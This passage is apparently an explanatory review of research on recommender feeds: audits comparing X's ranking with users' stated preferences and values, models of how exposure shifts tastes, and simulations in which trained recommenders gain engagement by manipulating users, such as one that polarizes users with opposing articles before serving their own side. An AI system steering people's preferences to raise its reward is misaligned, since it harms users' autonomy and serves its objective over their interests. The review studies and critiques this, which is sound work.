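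Another explanation is that the survey asked about one tweet at a time. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults judged their news feeds as a whole and weighed the diversity and balance of the views in them. A user could say no to each of five tweets from the other party and still want a feed that includes one or two, a preference that questions about single tweets can't measure.

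The pool was also small, and engagement had selected about half of it. Users might have welcomed civil tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them. A platform has far more posts to choose from, though it would have to predict most answers instead of asking users about every post. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already use models of survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can improve retention. Engagement still dominates those rankings.

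If a user says yes to 14 tweets and the timeline has room for ten, the ranking has to leave out four that she wants. In a variant of the test, the researchers broke such ties by choosing the less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostile content without increasing users' exposure to their own side. A platform could therefore make a feed less hostile while still giving people tweets they said they wanted, at least when they say yes to more tweets than fit.

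### Stated values and the For You feed

The second audit asked users about their values, a broader subject than tweets. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024. They chose participants to match national proportions for ethnicity, gender and party. The users completed a survey based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which include caring for others, tradition, societal security and the preservation of nature.

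These are stated values, not stated preferences about posts. Someone who cares deeply about nature may not want to read about it on X. The audit tests whether a feed reflects what people find important, which is related to but different from whether it contains what they want.

A browser extension collected posts from each user's Following feed, which contains posts from accounts the user follows, and For You feed, which X's algorithm selects. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed. People often disagree about which values a post expresses, so the researchers adapted the labels to differences between raters. They then measured how much more or less likely a post from a followed account was to appear in the For You feed if it expressed a particular value. They compared only posts from followed accounts, so the result can't be due to posts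 from strangers, as it might be in the Twitter audit.

The algorithm gave the biggest boost to posts about following rules, societal security and tradition. It demoted posts about caring, being dependable, concern for people in general and protecting nature.

To compare these results with users' values, Epstein and colleagues used the Spearman rank correlation. It is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n items without ties, it equals

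1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, security, nature, tradition. Ranked from most to least boosted by X, they are security, tradition, nature, caring. The differences in rank are 3 for caring, 1 for security, 0 for nature and 2 for tradition. The squares of these differences sum to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The researchers calculated this correlation for each user with all 19 values, then averaged it across users.

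| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What the algorithm amplified, replication | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People follow accounts that fit their values, and the algorithm then tends to promote the posts that fit less well. Across all users, the correlation between a post's fit with their values and its amplification was −0.15. The result for Democrats held up in the replication, while the result for Republicans is close to zero and changed sign. In an article republished by Stuff, members of the team wrote that amplification is more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans, but that ratio means little because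 the Republican figure could be zero.

The negative correlation describes how the algorithm selects from followed accounts, which mostly fit users' values. The selection tilts only mildly away from those values, so the For You feed as a whole may still fit them fairly well. Users thought that what X promoted fitted their values slightly, with average correlations of 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. An earlier study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), let people reorder their feeds by chosen values and found that the new order was uncorrelated with X's.

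### How replies could mislead the algorithm

If people mostly like and repost things that fit their values, an algorithm that learns from engagement should promote those things. Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the reason it doesn't. People often reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the study, but Twitter's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

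Suppose the algorithm is choosing between two posts for a Democrat. She agrees with one, and the other makes her angry.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts 1 | Score if a reply counts 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post she agrees with | 10% | 0.5% | 0.105 | 0.235 |
| Post that angers her | 1% | 2% | 0.030 | 0.550 |

She is more than three times as likely to react to the post she agrees with, but the algorithm ranks the other one first because it gives replies a heavy weight. When she sees that post, she may write an angry reply. The algorithm then predicts that she is more likely to respond to posts of this kind and shows her more of them, which gives her more to argue with. Republicans would be less prone to this loop because the posts they reply to fit their values slightly better.

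Replies are rare, but if each reply in the study counted 27 and each like or repost counted 1, replies would account for about two thirds of the total.

Epstein and colleagues measured the correlations, but the weight on replies comes from code that Twitter released in 2023, more than a year before they collected the feeds. They inferred the loop that connects the correlations to the weight. They say their findings are consistent with this explanation, but that it still needs a causal test with more data. The article in Stuff makes a stronger claim, calling the weight "the smoking gun".

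The evidence about replies is thin. The researchers recorded what people did on X for 24 hours after copying their feeds, and only 149 participants produced usable reactions. Replies made up 6.8% of the 961 reactions, or about 65, which the researchers then split between two parties. These replies came after the feeds were copied, so they can't have shaped those feeds. The explanation assumes that people had been replying in much the same way before.

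Other explanations would produce a similar pattern. The posts that get the most reactions across X fit Republicans' values better than Democrats', so an algorithm that promotes whatever is popular would match Republicans' values better. An algorithm that boosted posts about tradition and security equally for everyone would do the same, if Republicans rate those values more highly. Neither explanation requires the algorithm to learn from a user's own replies. An experiment could separate these explanations by reducing the weight on replies for a random half of users and comparing what the algorithm then promotes to each half.

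X has made a change close to this, but has not published an experiment. After the study came out, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X no longer favoured replies in the same way. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that angry replies had been causing people to see more of the content that provoked them. The month before, X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* reports that Bier had previously complained that the reply section felt like a battleground with strangers.

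Bier was in a position to know, and his statement supports the proposed mechanism, but it includes no data or explanation of how X measured ragebait. The change makes sense if replies mean different things in different contexts. A reply to a friend is often a joke or a congratulation, while a reply to an unfamiliar politician is more often an argument. X still treats replies as a sign of interest, but now makes the small, sensible normative assumption that it matters whom people are replying to.

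Engagement can reflect what people value. The study found that users were less likely to like or repost content they disagreed with, and likes and reposts were over 90% of the reactions it recorded. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university institute that partly funded the study, however, states that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. A platform could learn a good deal about users' values from their behaviour if it gave more weight to reposts and less to arguments.

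### Whether stated values are only aspirations

A sceptic could accept all of these measurements and still defend the algorithm. People like to think of themselves as caring and fair-minded, and may say so in a survey, but what they do when nobody is judging them could be a better guide to what they want. Economists have long distrusted stated preferences partly for this reason. Someone who replies to an infuriating politician every evening, for example, may enjoy the fight or think it a duty.

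The behaviour in the second audit is some evidence that users sincerely hold the values they state, since the accounts they follow and the posts they like and repost fit those values. These are choices too, and following an account is usually more deliberate than writing a quick reply. But other people can see whom someone follows and what they repost, so a person keeping up appearances might also follow and repost things that fit their stated values.

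I find the first audit more persuasive because its participants did not answer like people trying to look good. They said they wanted to see many tweets that attacked their opponents, and they rated the engagement-based timeline slightly higher overall. They were also judging particular tweets, so their answers were less likely to reflect ideals than if they had been asked whether they value tolerance.

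The wording of the question still matters. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* distinguished between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should prioritize, and their judgements partly reflected what they thought other people ought to see. Such judgements are closer to opinions about public life than to preferences about one's own feed. A platform that used them to rank a person's feed could end up showing her what she thinks is good for other people.

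*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to want (their second-order preferences). People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more. But they felt their time was better spent with the second kind, and they were more willing to pay for that service and to use it again.

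The sceptic is right that people enjoy what tempts them, and a feed that ignored this would be duller. But following people's stated ideals made them more willing to come back, which should not have happened if those ideals were only for show. Epstein argues for asking users, telling 404 Media that people pause to think about what they care about when they state their values, whereas a platform learns from their knee-jerk reactions. Epstein also called a feed that only ever matched a person's values "a very scary and dark reality", and speculated that many people would ask for variety if given the chance.

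## How exposure changes preferences: models of feedback between users and feeds

Both audits compared a feed with what its users wanted or valued at the time. But months of using a feed may change what people want, even if nobody designed the feed to do that. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) points out that even a myopic recommender, which doesn't plan ahead, can cause systematic and undesirable shifts in what users want.

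### How experience changes liking

In 1968, someone attended a course at Oregon State University covered from head to foot in a black bag. The other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. People tend to like things more as they become familiar, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of this and two other effects in feed-like settings. In one experiment, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products in different proportions. Each additional viewing raised their rating of a shape's attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity, the gain was only 0.03 points. These ratings measure attitudes, and a shape can gain a few tenths of a point without becoming a person's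 favorite.

The second effect is operant conditioning, in which people and animals repeat behaviour that brings a reward. B. F. Skinner's hungry rats pressed a button more and more often when it released food. In a feed, a clip that turns out better than expected may lead a viewer to choose similar ones. Curmei and colleagues caution that this research is about behaviour, so applying it to preferences requires a further assumption. The rat may want food as much as it did before and have learned only how to get it.

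The third is hedonic adaptation, the fading of pleasure over time. In one study, listeners rated a song 15 points lower on a 100-point scale after a minute than after ten seconds. In another, people's enjoyment of a painting fell by about 12 points over three 15-second viewings. These experiments were too short to show much about what happens over months of use.

People may also work out what they like by looking at what they have done. Ariely and Norton (2008), in *How actions create--not just reveal--preferences*, argue that people often act because of a passing circumstance and then mistake its influence for a stable taste. For example, thinking about the digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for a bottle of wine. People can then repeat what they did before because they infer that they must have enjoyed it, which Norton and Ariely call "self-herding" (quoted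 in Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011, *Preference Change Through Choice*). A viewer who watched three woodworking clips because nothing else would load might conclude that she likes woodworking.

This is hard to demonstrate. In classic experiments on the related idea of cognitive dissonance, people rated two items about equally, chose one, and then rated the chosen item higher and the other lower. *Neural correlates of cognitive dissonance and choice-induced preference change* describes a serious objection to these studies that Chen and Risen raised in 2010. Ratings are imprecise, so someone who gives two posters 6 out of 10 may already like one slightly more, and she will tend to choose it. Her later ratings may then differ because of that earlier preference, not because she made a choice. The classic design can't be used to separate these two explanations, though choosing may still change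 preferences.

### Three equations and three predictions

Curmei and colleagues turned the first three effects into equations. They describe a user by a list of numbers for how much she likes various features of content, and each clip by a matching list. With a single feature, such as sport, the rules are:

Mere exposure: new liking = old + γ × (clip − old)

Operant conditioning: new liking = old + γ × |surprise| × (±clip − old)

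Hedonic adaptation: new liking = old + γ × (baseline − old)

γ is how fast the user changes. Surprise depends on the difference between her rating of the clip and the average of her recent ratings, weighted toward the latest. The sign before "clip" is plus if she rated the clip above that average and minus if she rated it below.

Consider a viewer whose liking for sport is −0.5. She sees a sports clip with a value of 1, and γ is 0.1.

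| Rule | Liking for sport after one clip |
|---|---|
| Mere exposure | −0.35 |
| Operant conditioning, recent clips averaged −0.8 | −0.46 |
| Operant conditioning, recent clips averaged 0 | −0.52 |
| Hedonic adaptation, baseline of −0.5 | −0.50 |

Under mere exposure, she would mildly like sport after four clips. Under hedonic adaptation alone, her preference would stay at −0.5 however many clips she saw. Under operant conditioning, the same clip can either increase or decrease how much she likes sport, depending on what she watched before it.

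The rules also predict different patterns over time. Curmei and colleagues simulated recommenders that learned from users whose preferences followed each rule. With mere exposure and some randomness in the recommendations, users' tastes shifted from one kind of content to another while their ratings stayed fairly steady. With operant conditioning, ratings rose and fell repeatedly. Good clips raised a user's expectations until ordinary ones disappointed her. She then lost interest and started again with something else.

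A platform could look for these patterns in its logs, but Curmei and colleagues did not test the models on real users. They found no evidence of such waves in the psychology literature and acknowledge that their equation may be wrong.

### Moving toward some clips and away from others

The mere exposure equation moves a user toward every clip she sees, including those she hates. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a rule in which her reaction determines the direction. If p is her preference and q is the clip, then

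new p = p + η × (p · q) × q, rescaled to length 1

The product p · q is her affinity for the clip, found by multiplying the matching numbers in p and q and adding the results. The step size η determines how much one clip changes her preferences. They move toward the clip if her affinity is positive and away from it if her affinity is negative.

Suppose a viewer has the preference (0.8, 0.6), where the first number is how much she likes comedy and the second is how much she favours content that supports cycling over content that attacks it. A pure comedy clip is (1, 0), so her affinity for it is 0.8. With a step size of 0.5, watching it adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to her first number, which gives (1.2, 0.6). Dividing by the length of this vector, √(1.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.34, gives (0.89, 0.45).

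A rant against cyclists is (0, −1), and her affinity for it is −0.6. The rule adds 0.5 × (−0.6) × (−1) = 0.3 to her second number.

| Clip | Affinity | Before rescaling | New preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy (1, 0) | 0.8 | (1.2, 0.6) | (0.89, 0.45) |
| Rant against cyclists (0, −1) | −0.6 | (0.8, 0.9) | (0.66, 0.75) |

The rant increases her interest in cycling. The comedy clip reduces it, even though the clip has nothing to do with cycling, because rescaling keeps only the relative strengths of her interests.

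If she sees the comedy clip five times in a row, her preference becomes (0.995, 0.10). Dean and Morgenstern prove that repeating any clip makes a user's preference converge to the clip if her initial affinity for it is positive, and to its opposite if her affinity is negative. So if everyone sees the same clip repeatedly, people who began with almost identical mild opinions on either side of zero end up at opposite extremes.

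Under this rule, a platform can earn high ratings very easily. At the same step size, a viewer's affinity for a clip rises from 0.1 to 0.93 after eight showings. The platform could then report that she loves its recommendations, even though it chose the clip almost at random. When each user repeatedly sees the clip closest to her tastes, people who started with somewhat different tastes converge on the same clip. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of variety mode collapse.

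They also look for recommendations that leave preferences roughly where they were. A random mix of clips can do this if the clips lie on different sides of the user's preference, so that their pulls cancel out on average. For the viewer above, the mix might include one clip with slightly more comedy than she would choose and another with slightly more cycling. Always showing her the closest clip doesn't work, because even a small mismatch pulls her in the same direction every time. The mix is guaranteed to work only with a suitable range of clips, a user who becomes less impressionable over time, and knowledge of what she wanted at the start. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions for inferring that starting point from her reactions, which is difficult because every clip shown to test her tastes also changes them.

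### When the recommender learns from the user

In these examples, someone chooses the clips in advance, but a real feed updates its estimate of the user after each reaction. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), a study from Harvard and Facebook, models both the changes in the user's preferences and the changes in the feed's estimate of them.

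In this model, the recommender gives each item a score s and predicts that the user will like it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It shows items at random, with high-scoring ones more likely to appear, then adjusts the scores according to what she likes. The main assumption is that the user drifts, meaning that she is slightly more likely than predicted to like items with positive scores and slightly less likely than predicted to like items with negative ones. The difference from the prediction is largest at moderate scores and fades at extreme ones, where her opinion is already firm.

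| Score | Predicted chance of a like | Actual chance with mild drift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 38% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 69% |
| 1 | 73% | 78% |

At a score of 0.5, the recommender gets more likes than it predicted, so it raises the score. The same thing happens at a score of 1. Each correction is reasonable, but the prediction is always too low.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that if the items vary in every feature the recommender tracks, its estimates can settle at only one point, where every score is zero. That point is unstable, so once the user has even a slight leaning, the estimates grow with every update. Facebook, in its summary of the research, makes the stronger claim that no fixed point exists. Kalimeris and colleagues leave how fast the estimates grow as an open question.

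In simulations using invented items and real film and song ratings, scores moved toward the extremes, and the recommender concentrated on items similar to those it had ranked highly at the start. Both effects were stronger for more impressionable users. The range of recommendations narrowed faster when the recommender kept more closely to its top-scoring items.

The result depends heavily on how the model defines drift. In the model, the recommender's estimate directly affects what the user truly likes, and Curmei and colleagues object that this may get cause and effect wrong. If the recommender mistakenly gives boxing a score of 0.5 for someone who can't stand it, then in the model she has a 69% chance of liking a boxing clip. A real user would dislike the clip, and her reaction would correct the mistake.

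Real browsing data give another reason for caution. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West note in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* that automated accounts reach increasingly extreme content when they blindly follow recommendations, but that records of real users suggest people mostly reach such content in other ways, such as through links from other websites.

### Remedies for amplification

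Kalimeris and colleagues also simulated ways to limit amplification of problematic content. Removing most of it did not prevent amplification. Even when it made up only 0.1% of all items, users with an initial interest in it became steadily more likely to see it, because similar ordinary items led them to it. Making the recommender update its estimates more slowly worked better and kept recommendations more varied.

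They then tested a different remedy on Facebook's video feed, where changing how the recommender learned was not practical. They selected users who had been shown borderline nudity, which Facebook's rules allowed, in more than a quarter of their videos over a week. For half of these users, they multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. The test lasted three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group. The treated users saw less of this content than the others, and the gap grew over time. Their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

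This is good evidence that the feed had been showing these people too much borderline content, even if the only goal was engagement. It isn't evidence that their preferences had drifted, because the researchers didn't measure preferences. The users may never have wanted that much borderline content, or they may have become bored with it.

### Algorithms that assume fixed preferences

Most recommenders assume that a user's preferences are fixed and learn about them from her reactions. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) examine what happens when users' preferences instead shift toward what they are shown. They study a contextual bandit, an algorithm that mostly recommends what has worked for similar users but sometimes tries other items to learn more. Under some conditions, it still learns what users like even though it assumes their preferences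 are fixed. But it can polarize them if it explores little. Exploring makes a feed less accurate in the short term, but it may therefore also keep users' tastes from narrowing.

Unlike the Facebook model, some models of feedback have a stable point. In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), a user's tastes settle if the way of recommending stays fixed, but they may settle somewhere bad. One natural method chooses the best recommendations for her current tastes, works out what tastes those would produce, and repeats until nothing changes. The paper constructs a case in which this method stops while she still has some chance of choosing harmful content.

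Users may also resist the feed's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less often when their opinions have moved too far from where they began. Suppose a user starts at 0 on some issue and the feed keeps offering content at 1. After each click, her new opinion is 40% her original one, 30% her current one and 30% the content. If she always clicks, she settles at about 0.43. If she stops, her opinion moves more than half of the remaining distance back to 0 at each step. This recovery follows from the assumption that people are drawn back to their original views, a form of hedonic adaptation. If her friends keep clicking, their changed opinions can still influence her.

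### A campaign that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a large experiment run from 29 April to 6 May 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

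The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. If they were using the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the scores of these reminders until one appeared in their feed. Each person therefore got at most one boosted reminder, while the average user sees about 400 videos a day. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 from the rest. A reminder reached 18.5% of the campaign users and 2.3% of the others.

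During the campaign, night-time use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Estimates by week show how long the difference lasted:

| | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night-time use | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No clear difference |

These averages include the many people who never saw a reminder. If the reminders account for the whole difference, they raised night-time use during the campaign by about 93% among people who saw one because of the boost. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video, but the assignment was random and the groups had behaved alike the week before. People who never opened the app at night during the campaign showed no difference in use.

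Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to what the recommender learned about viewers' preferences. Suppose a viewer's ideal share of celebrity content is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the recommender's estimate is 0.5. It shows her too little of this content to correct this estimate. In their model, the quality of the match is 1 minus the squared error, so it starts at 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The boosted reminder produces a reaction that the recommender would not otherwise have observed. If this raises the estimate to 0.85, the match improves to 0.9975, and she watches more even after the boost ends.

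The lasting changes in people's feeds are evidence for this. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games had a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the campaign group than in the control group. Anime's share was 2.5% larger and books' was 2.4% smaller. Categories popular with fans of celebrity content generally gained the most. These are relative changes, so games rose only from about 3.9% to 4.1% of the feed. Celebrity entertainment itself gained 0.6%. Such small shifts between categories are unlikely to explain much of the extra viewing. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category.

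Their evidence for this is that people watched a larger proportion of the videos they were shown in almost every category. But people would also do this if they had become keener on short videos. Luo and colleagues found no clear link between the increase in each category and celebrity content, which counts against the idea that the reminders advertised that content. Use of live streams, which the campaign didn't affect directly, stayed the same. This makes a general attachment to the platform less likely, though the researchers accept that they can't rule it out.

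The experiment doesn't show whether anyone's tastes changed. The model assumes they stayed fixed, and the researchers measured viewing without asking people what they wanted. The researchers also looked for larger changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most to learn about them. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

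Habit is another possible explanation. People who stayed up late during the campaign may have kept doing so for a while, as participants in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment kept using social media less after the payments stopped. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns rather than change the mix of categories. But the recommender uses the time of day. If people watch more games and anime at 3 a.m., later nights could change the mix even if the recommender learned nothing new about their tastes.

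A further experiment could distinguish between these explanations by preventing the recommender from learning from the reactions of a random half of the campaign group. If that half's night-time use stayed high, the cause would lie in the users. If it fell back while the other half's stayed high, the cause would be the recommender's learning. Researchers could then test whether tastes had changed by offering the campaign and control groups the same choice of videos, at the same hour, in a feed that had learned from neither group.

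## A simulated recommender that gains by changing its users' preferences

In the models of the previous section, feeds change people's tastes as a by-product of showing them what they seem to like. The computer scientist Stuart Russell goes further in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, arguing that an algorithm trained to maximize clicks learns to change its users, because it can get more clicks from people whose choices are easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, he says, so the algorithm pushes people towards extremes. He says the consequences include the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of NATO and the European Union.

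This combines three claims that need different evidence: that a recommender can score higher by changing what people want, that the algorithms companies run can find and use this opportunity, and that these algorithms have done so, with the political effects Russell names.

### Whether the gain is large enough to matter

One objection is that changing people is hard, so a recommender gains far more by serving the tastes they already have. Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of clicking clip A and a 5% chance of clicking clip B, but seeing B makes her slightly more predictable and raises her chance of clicking every later clip by 0.01 percentage points. Showing B instead of A loses 0.05 expected clicks now and gains 0.0001 with each later clip, so the recommender breaks even after 500 later clips.

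The average user of the Chinese platform where celebrities told viewers to go to bed sees about 400 videos a day, so if the change in the viewer lasts, B makes up for its initial loss in little more than a day. Detecting the effect is harder. At a click rate of about 10%, a difference of 0.01 percentage points reaches twice its standard error only after some 70 million viewings in each of two groups. A large platform collects that many quickly, but it also has to separate B's effect from the effects of everything else the same people watched. The objection therefore weakens the claim that real systems can find the opportunity more than it weakens the claim that the opportunity exists.

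Extreme posts also get immediate clicks, so a system that optimizes only for immediate clicks would show them even if they didn't change anyone's opinions. A feed full of extreme posts therefore isn't evidence that the algorithm gains by changing people. The test is whether training would have produced the same recommender if its recommendations had no effect on what people want.

### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

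*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender could cause one by changing who uses the service or what its users are interested in. A myopic recommender, whose training doesn't credit a recommendation with what happens later, may still stand to gain from such a change. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive hidden, and warn that a small change to the training method can reveal it.

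They demonstrate this with a game in which a learner repeatedly plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. A myopic learner should therefore always defect, earning −0.5 a round, while a learner that looked ahead would always cooperate and earn 0.

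Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still learned only from the current round, but copies that happened to cooperate scored better and spread, so large populations often ended up cooperating. Even without population-based training, the standard Q-learning algorithm, set to ignore all future rewards, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it attributed rewards from earlier cooperation to its current cooperation.

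The researchers also built a toy news recommender in which seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, so users' interests change whatever the training method. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy sooner and made interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't gain by changing users' interests.

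Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news recommender.

### A recommender that polarizes its users first

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) study recommenders trained with reinforcement learning. This training maximizes total reward over many steps, so it can credit a recommendation with later clicks. They say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change people's preferences.

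In their simulation, a recommender offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One of the five simulated users starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking either of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side gradually makes a user more likely to click articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized.

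The recommender can use this to get more clicks. Suppose each right-wing article shown to the left-wing user multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing ones by 1.1. If the recommender showed her 30 left-wing articles, she would click 12 on average. If it showed her seven right-wing articles first, she would click only 0.7 of them on average, but her chance of clicking a left-wing article would reach the 75% limit. She would then click about 17 of the 23 left-wing articles that followed.

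A recommender trained by Q-learning found a strategy of this kind. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side the user was on and the second quarter showing mostly articles from the other side. In the second half, it showed mostly articles from the user's own side. It did this to left-wing and right-wing users but not to the centrist, whom it couldn't polarize. The opposing articles were unlikely to be clicked, so short-term gain can't explain why it chose them.

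However, a much cruder rule earned about as much reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy although a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the result also supports the objection that the gain is small, since tampering brought little extra reward even in a simulation designed to allow it. The comparison is imperfect evidence for either view, because the crude rule's random articles would have polarized some users by accident.

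### Forecasting preference shifts from past choices

In both demonstrations, the researchers wrote the rules for how users change, but a company doesn't know those rules for its own users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes a way to learn them from past data, so that a company can estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before using it.

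In this model, a user's preferences are a hidden state that can change at every step. The recommender shows a slate (a set of items), and the user chooses one item. A neural network takes the user's past slates and choices and estimates the probability of each preference she might now have. A fixed choice rule turns these probabilities into a prediction of what she will choose from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the recorded choices, so it can estimate how preferences change even though they are never observed.

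To test a new recommender, the method starts with the network's estimate of a user's preferences. The recommender picks a slate, and the method draws a simulated choice from it, adds the slate and the choice to her history, and estimates her preferences again. The method repeats this for many steps and many users to forecast how preferences would change.

The method depends on knowing the choice rule. Carroll and colleagues argue that the inference would probably be too difficult without this or some other assumption, which is a practical version of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. When they used a somewhat inaccurate rule, the estimates stayed close to those of a method given the exact way preferences change, but larger errors in the rule gave worse results. They acknowledge that different beliefs about a user's preferences can imply exactly the same choices, though this caused no trouble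 in their experiments.

### Users who are more predictable in one place

Nobody can check a forecast against real people's hidden preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item. Engagement depends on the angle between them and falls from 1 when the directions match, to 0 when they are at right angles, to −1 when they are opposite.

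The users choose by the logit rule, but their consistency, b, depends on their position on the circle. It peaks at 1 at 80° and at 4 at 270°. Suppose half the items on a slate match a user's preference exactly and half are at right angles to it. She picks a matching item 73% of the time at 80° and 98% of the time at 270°, so her average engagement is 0.73 at 80° and 0.98 at 270°. She likes matching items equally at both positions but makes fewer mistakes at 270°, so a recommender that moves her there gets a third more engagement from the same mix of items.

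The simulated users' preferences shift towards the feed they expect to see. Carroll and colleagues adapted this part from an economic model in which people lean towards preferences that will be convenient to have. The users also overestimate how much of the next slate will be the content that was most common in the last one. After a slate with 60% cookery and 40% news, a user expects the next one to be 77% cookery, because the model cubes each share and then rescales them to add up to 100%. The user's preferences then tend to shift towards cookery, which such a feed would satisfy.

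All users started near 130°, much closer to the weaker peak at 80° than to the stronger one at 270°. When recommendations were random, most drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained for long-term engagement instead drove them to the region where they were most predictable. A myopic recommender pushed them the same way, though less strongly.

### Judging a recommender by other preferences

Engagement alone can't show what is wrong with this, because the long-horizon recommender gives people what they now want. Carroll and colleagues therefore also judge the items each user chose by her initial preferences, and by those she would have developed over the same time with random recommendations, which they use as a stand-in for natural change. Their ideal comparison would be a person who could see all the available content and fully control how her preferences developed, but nobody can collect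 data on such a person.

They then trained further recommenders to maximize the sum of all three scores, which penalizes a recommender for moving users far from either comparison. In these results, all the recommenders trained by interacting directly with the simulated users:

| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
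| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% over the myopic system. But the long-horizon system scored about zero when judged by users' initial preferences, the same as if users had chosen items at right angles to those preferences. Its score was negative when judged by the preferences users would have had under random recommendations.

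The penalized long-horizon system did much better on both measures, but engagement was 30% lower than under the unpenalized version, and lower even than under the plain myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it would be substantial for a company that depends on advertising.

The 16.05 is also the sum that the penalized system was trained to maximize, so it shows that training worked but is not independent evidence that users were better off. The penalized system may also have a drawback. In the same table, the items users chose under it fitted their initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), so the feed was still partly serving their old tastes. Carroll and colleagues themselves say that nobody should want a system that actively keeps preferences static.

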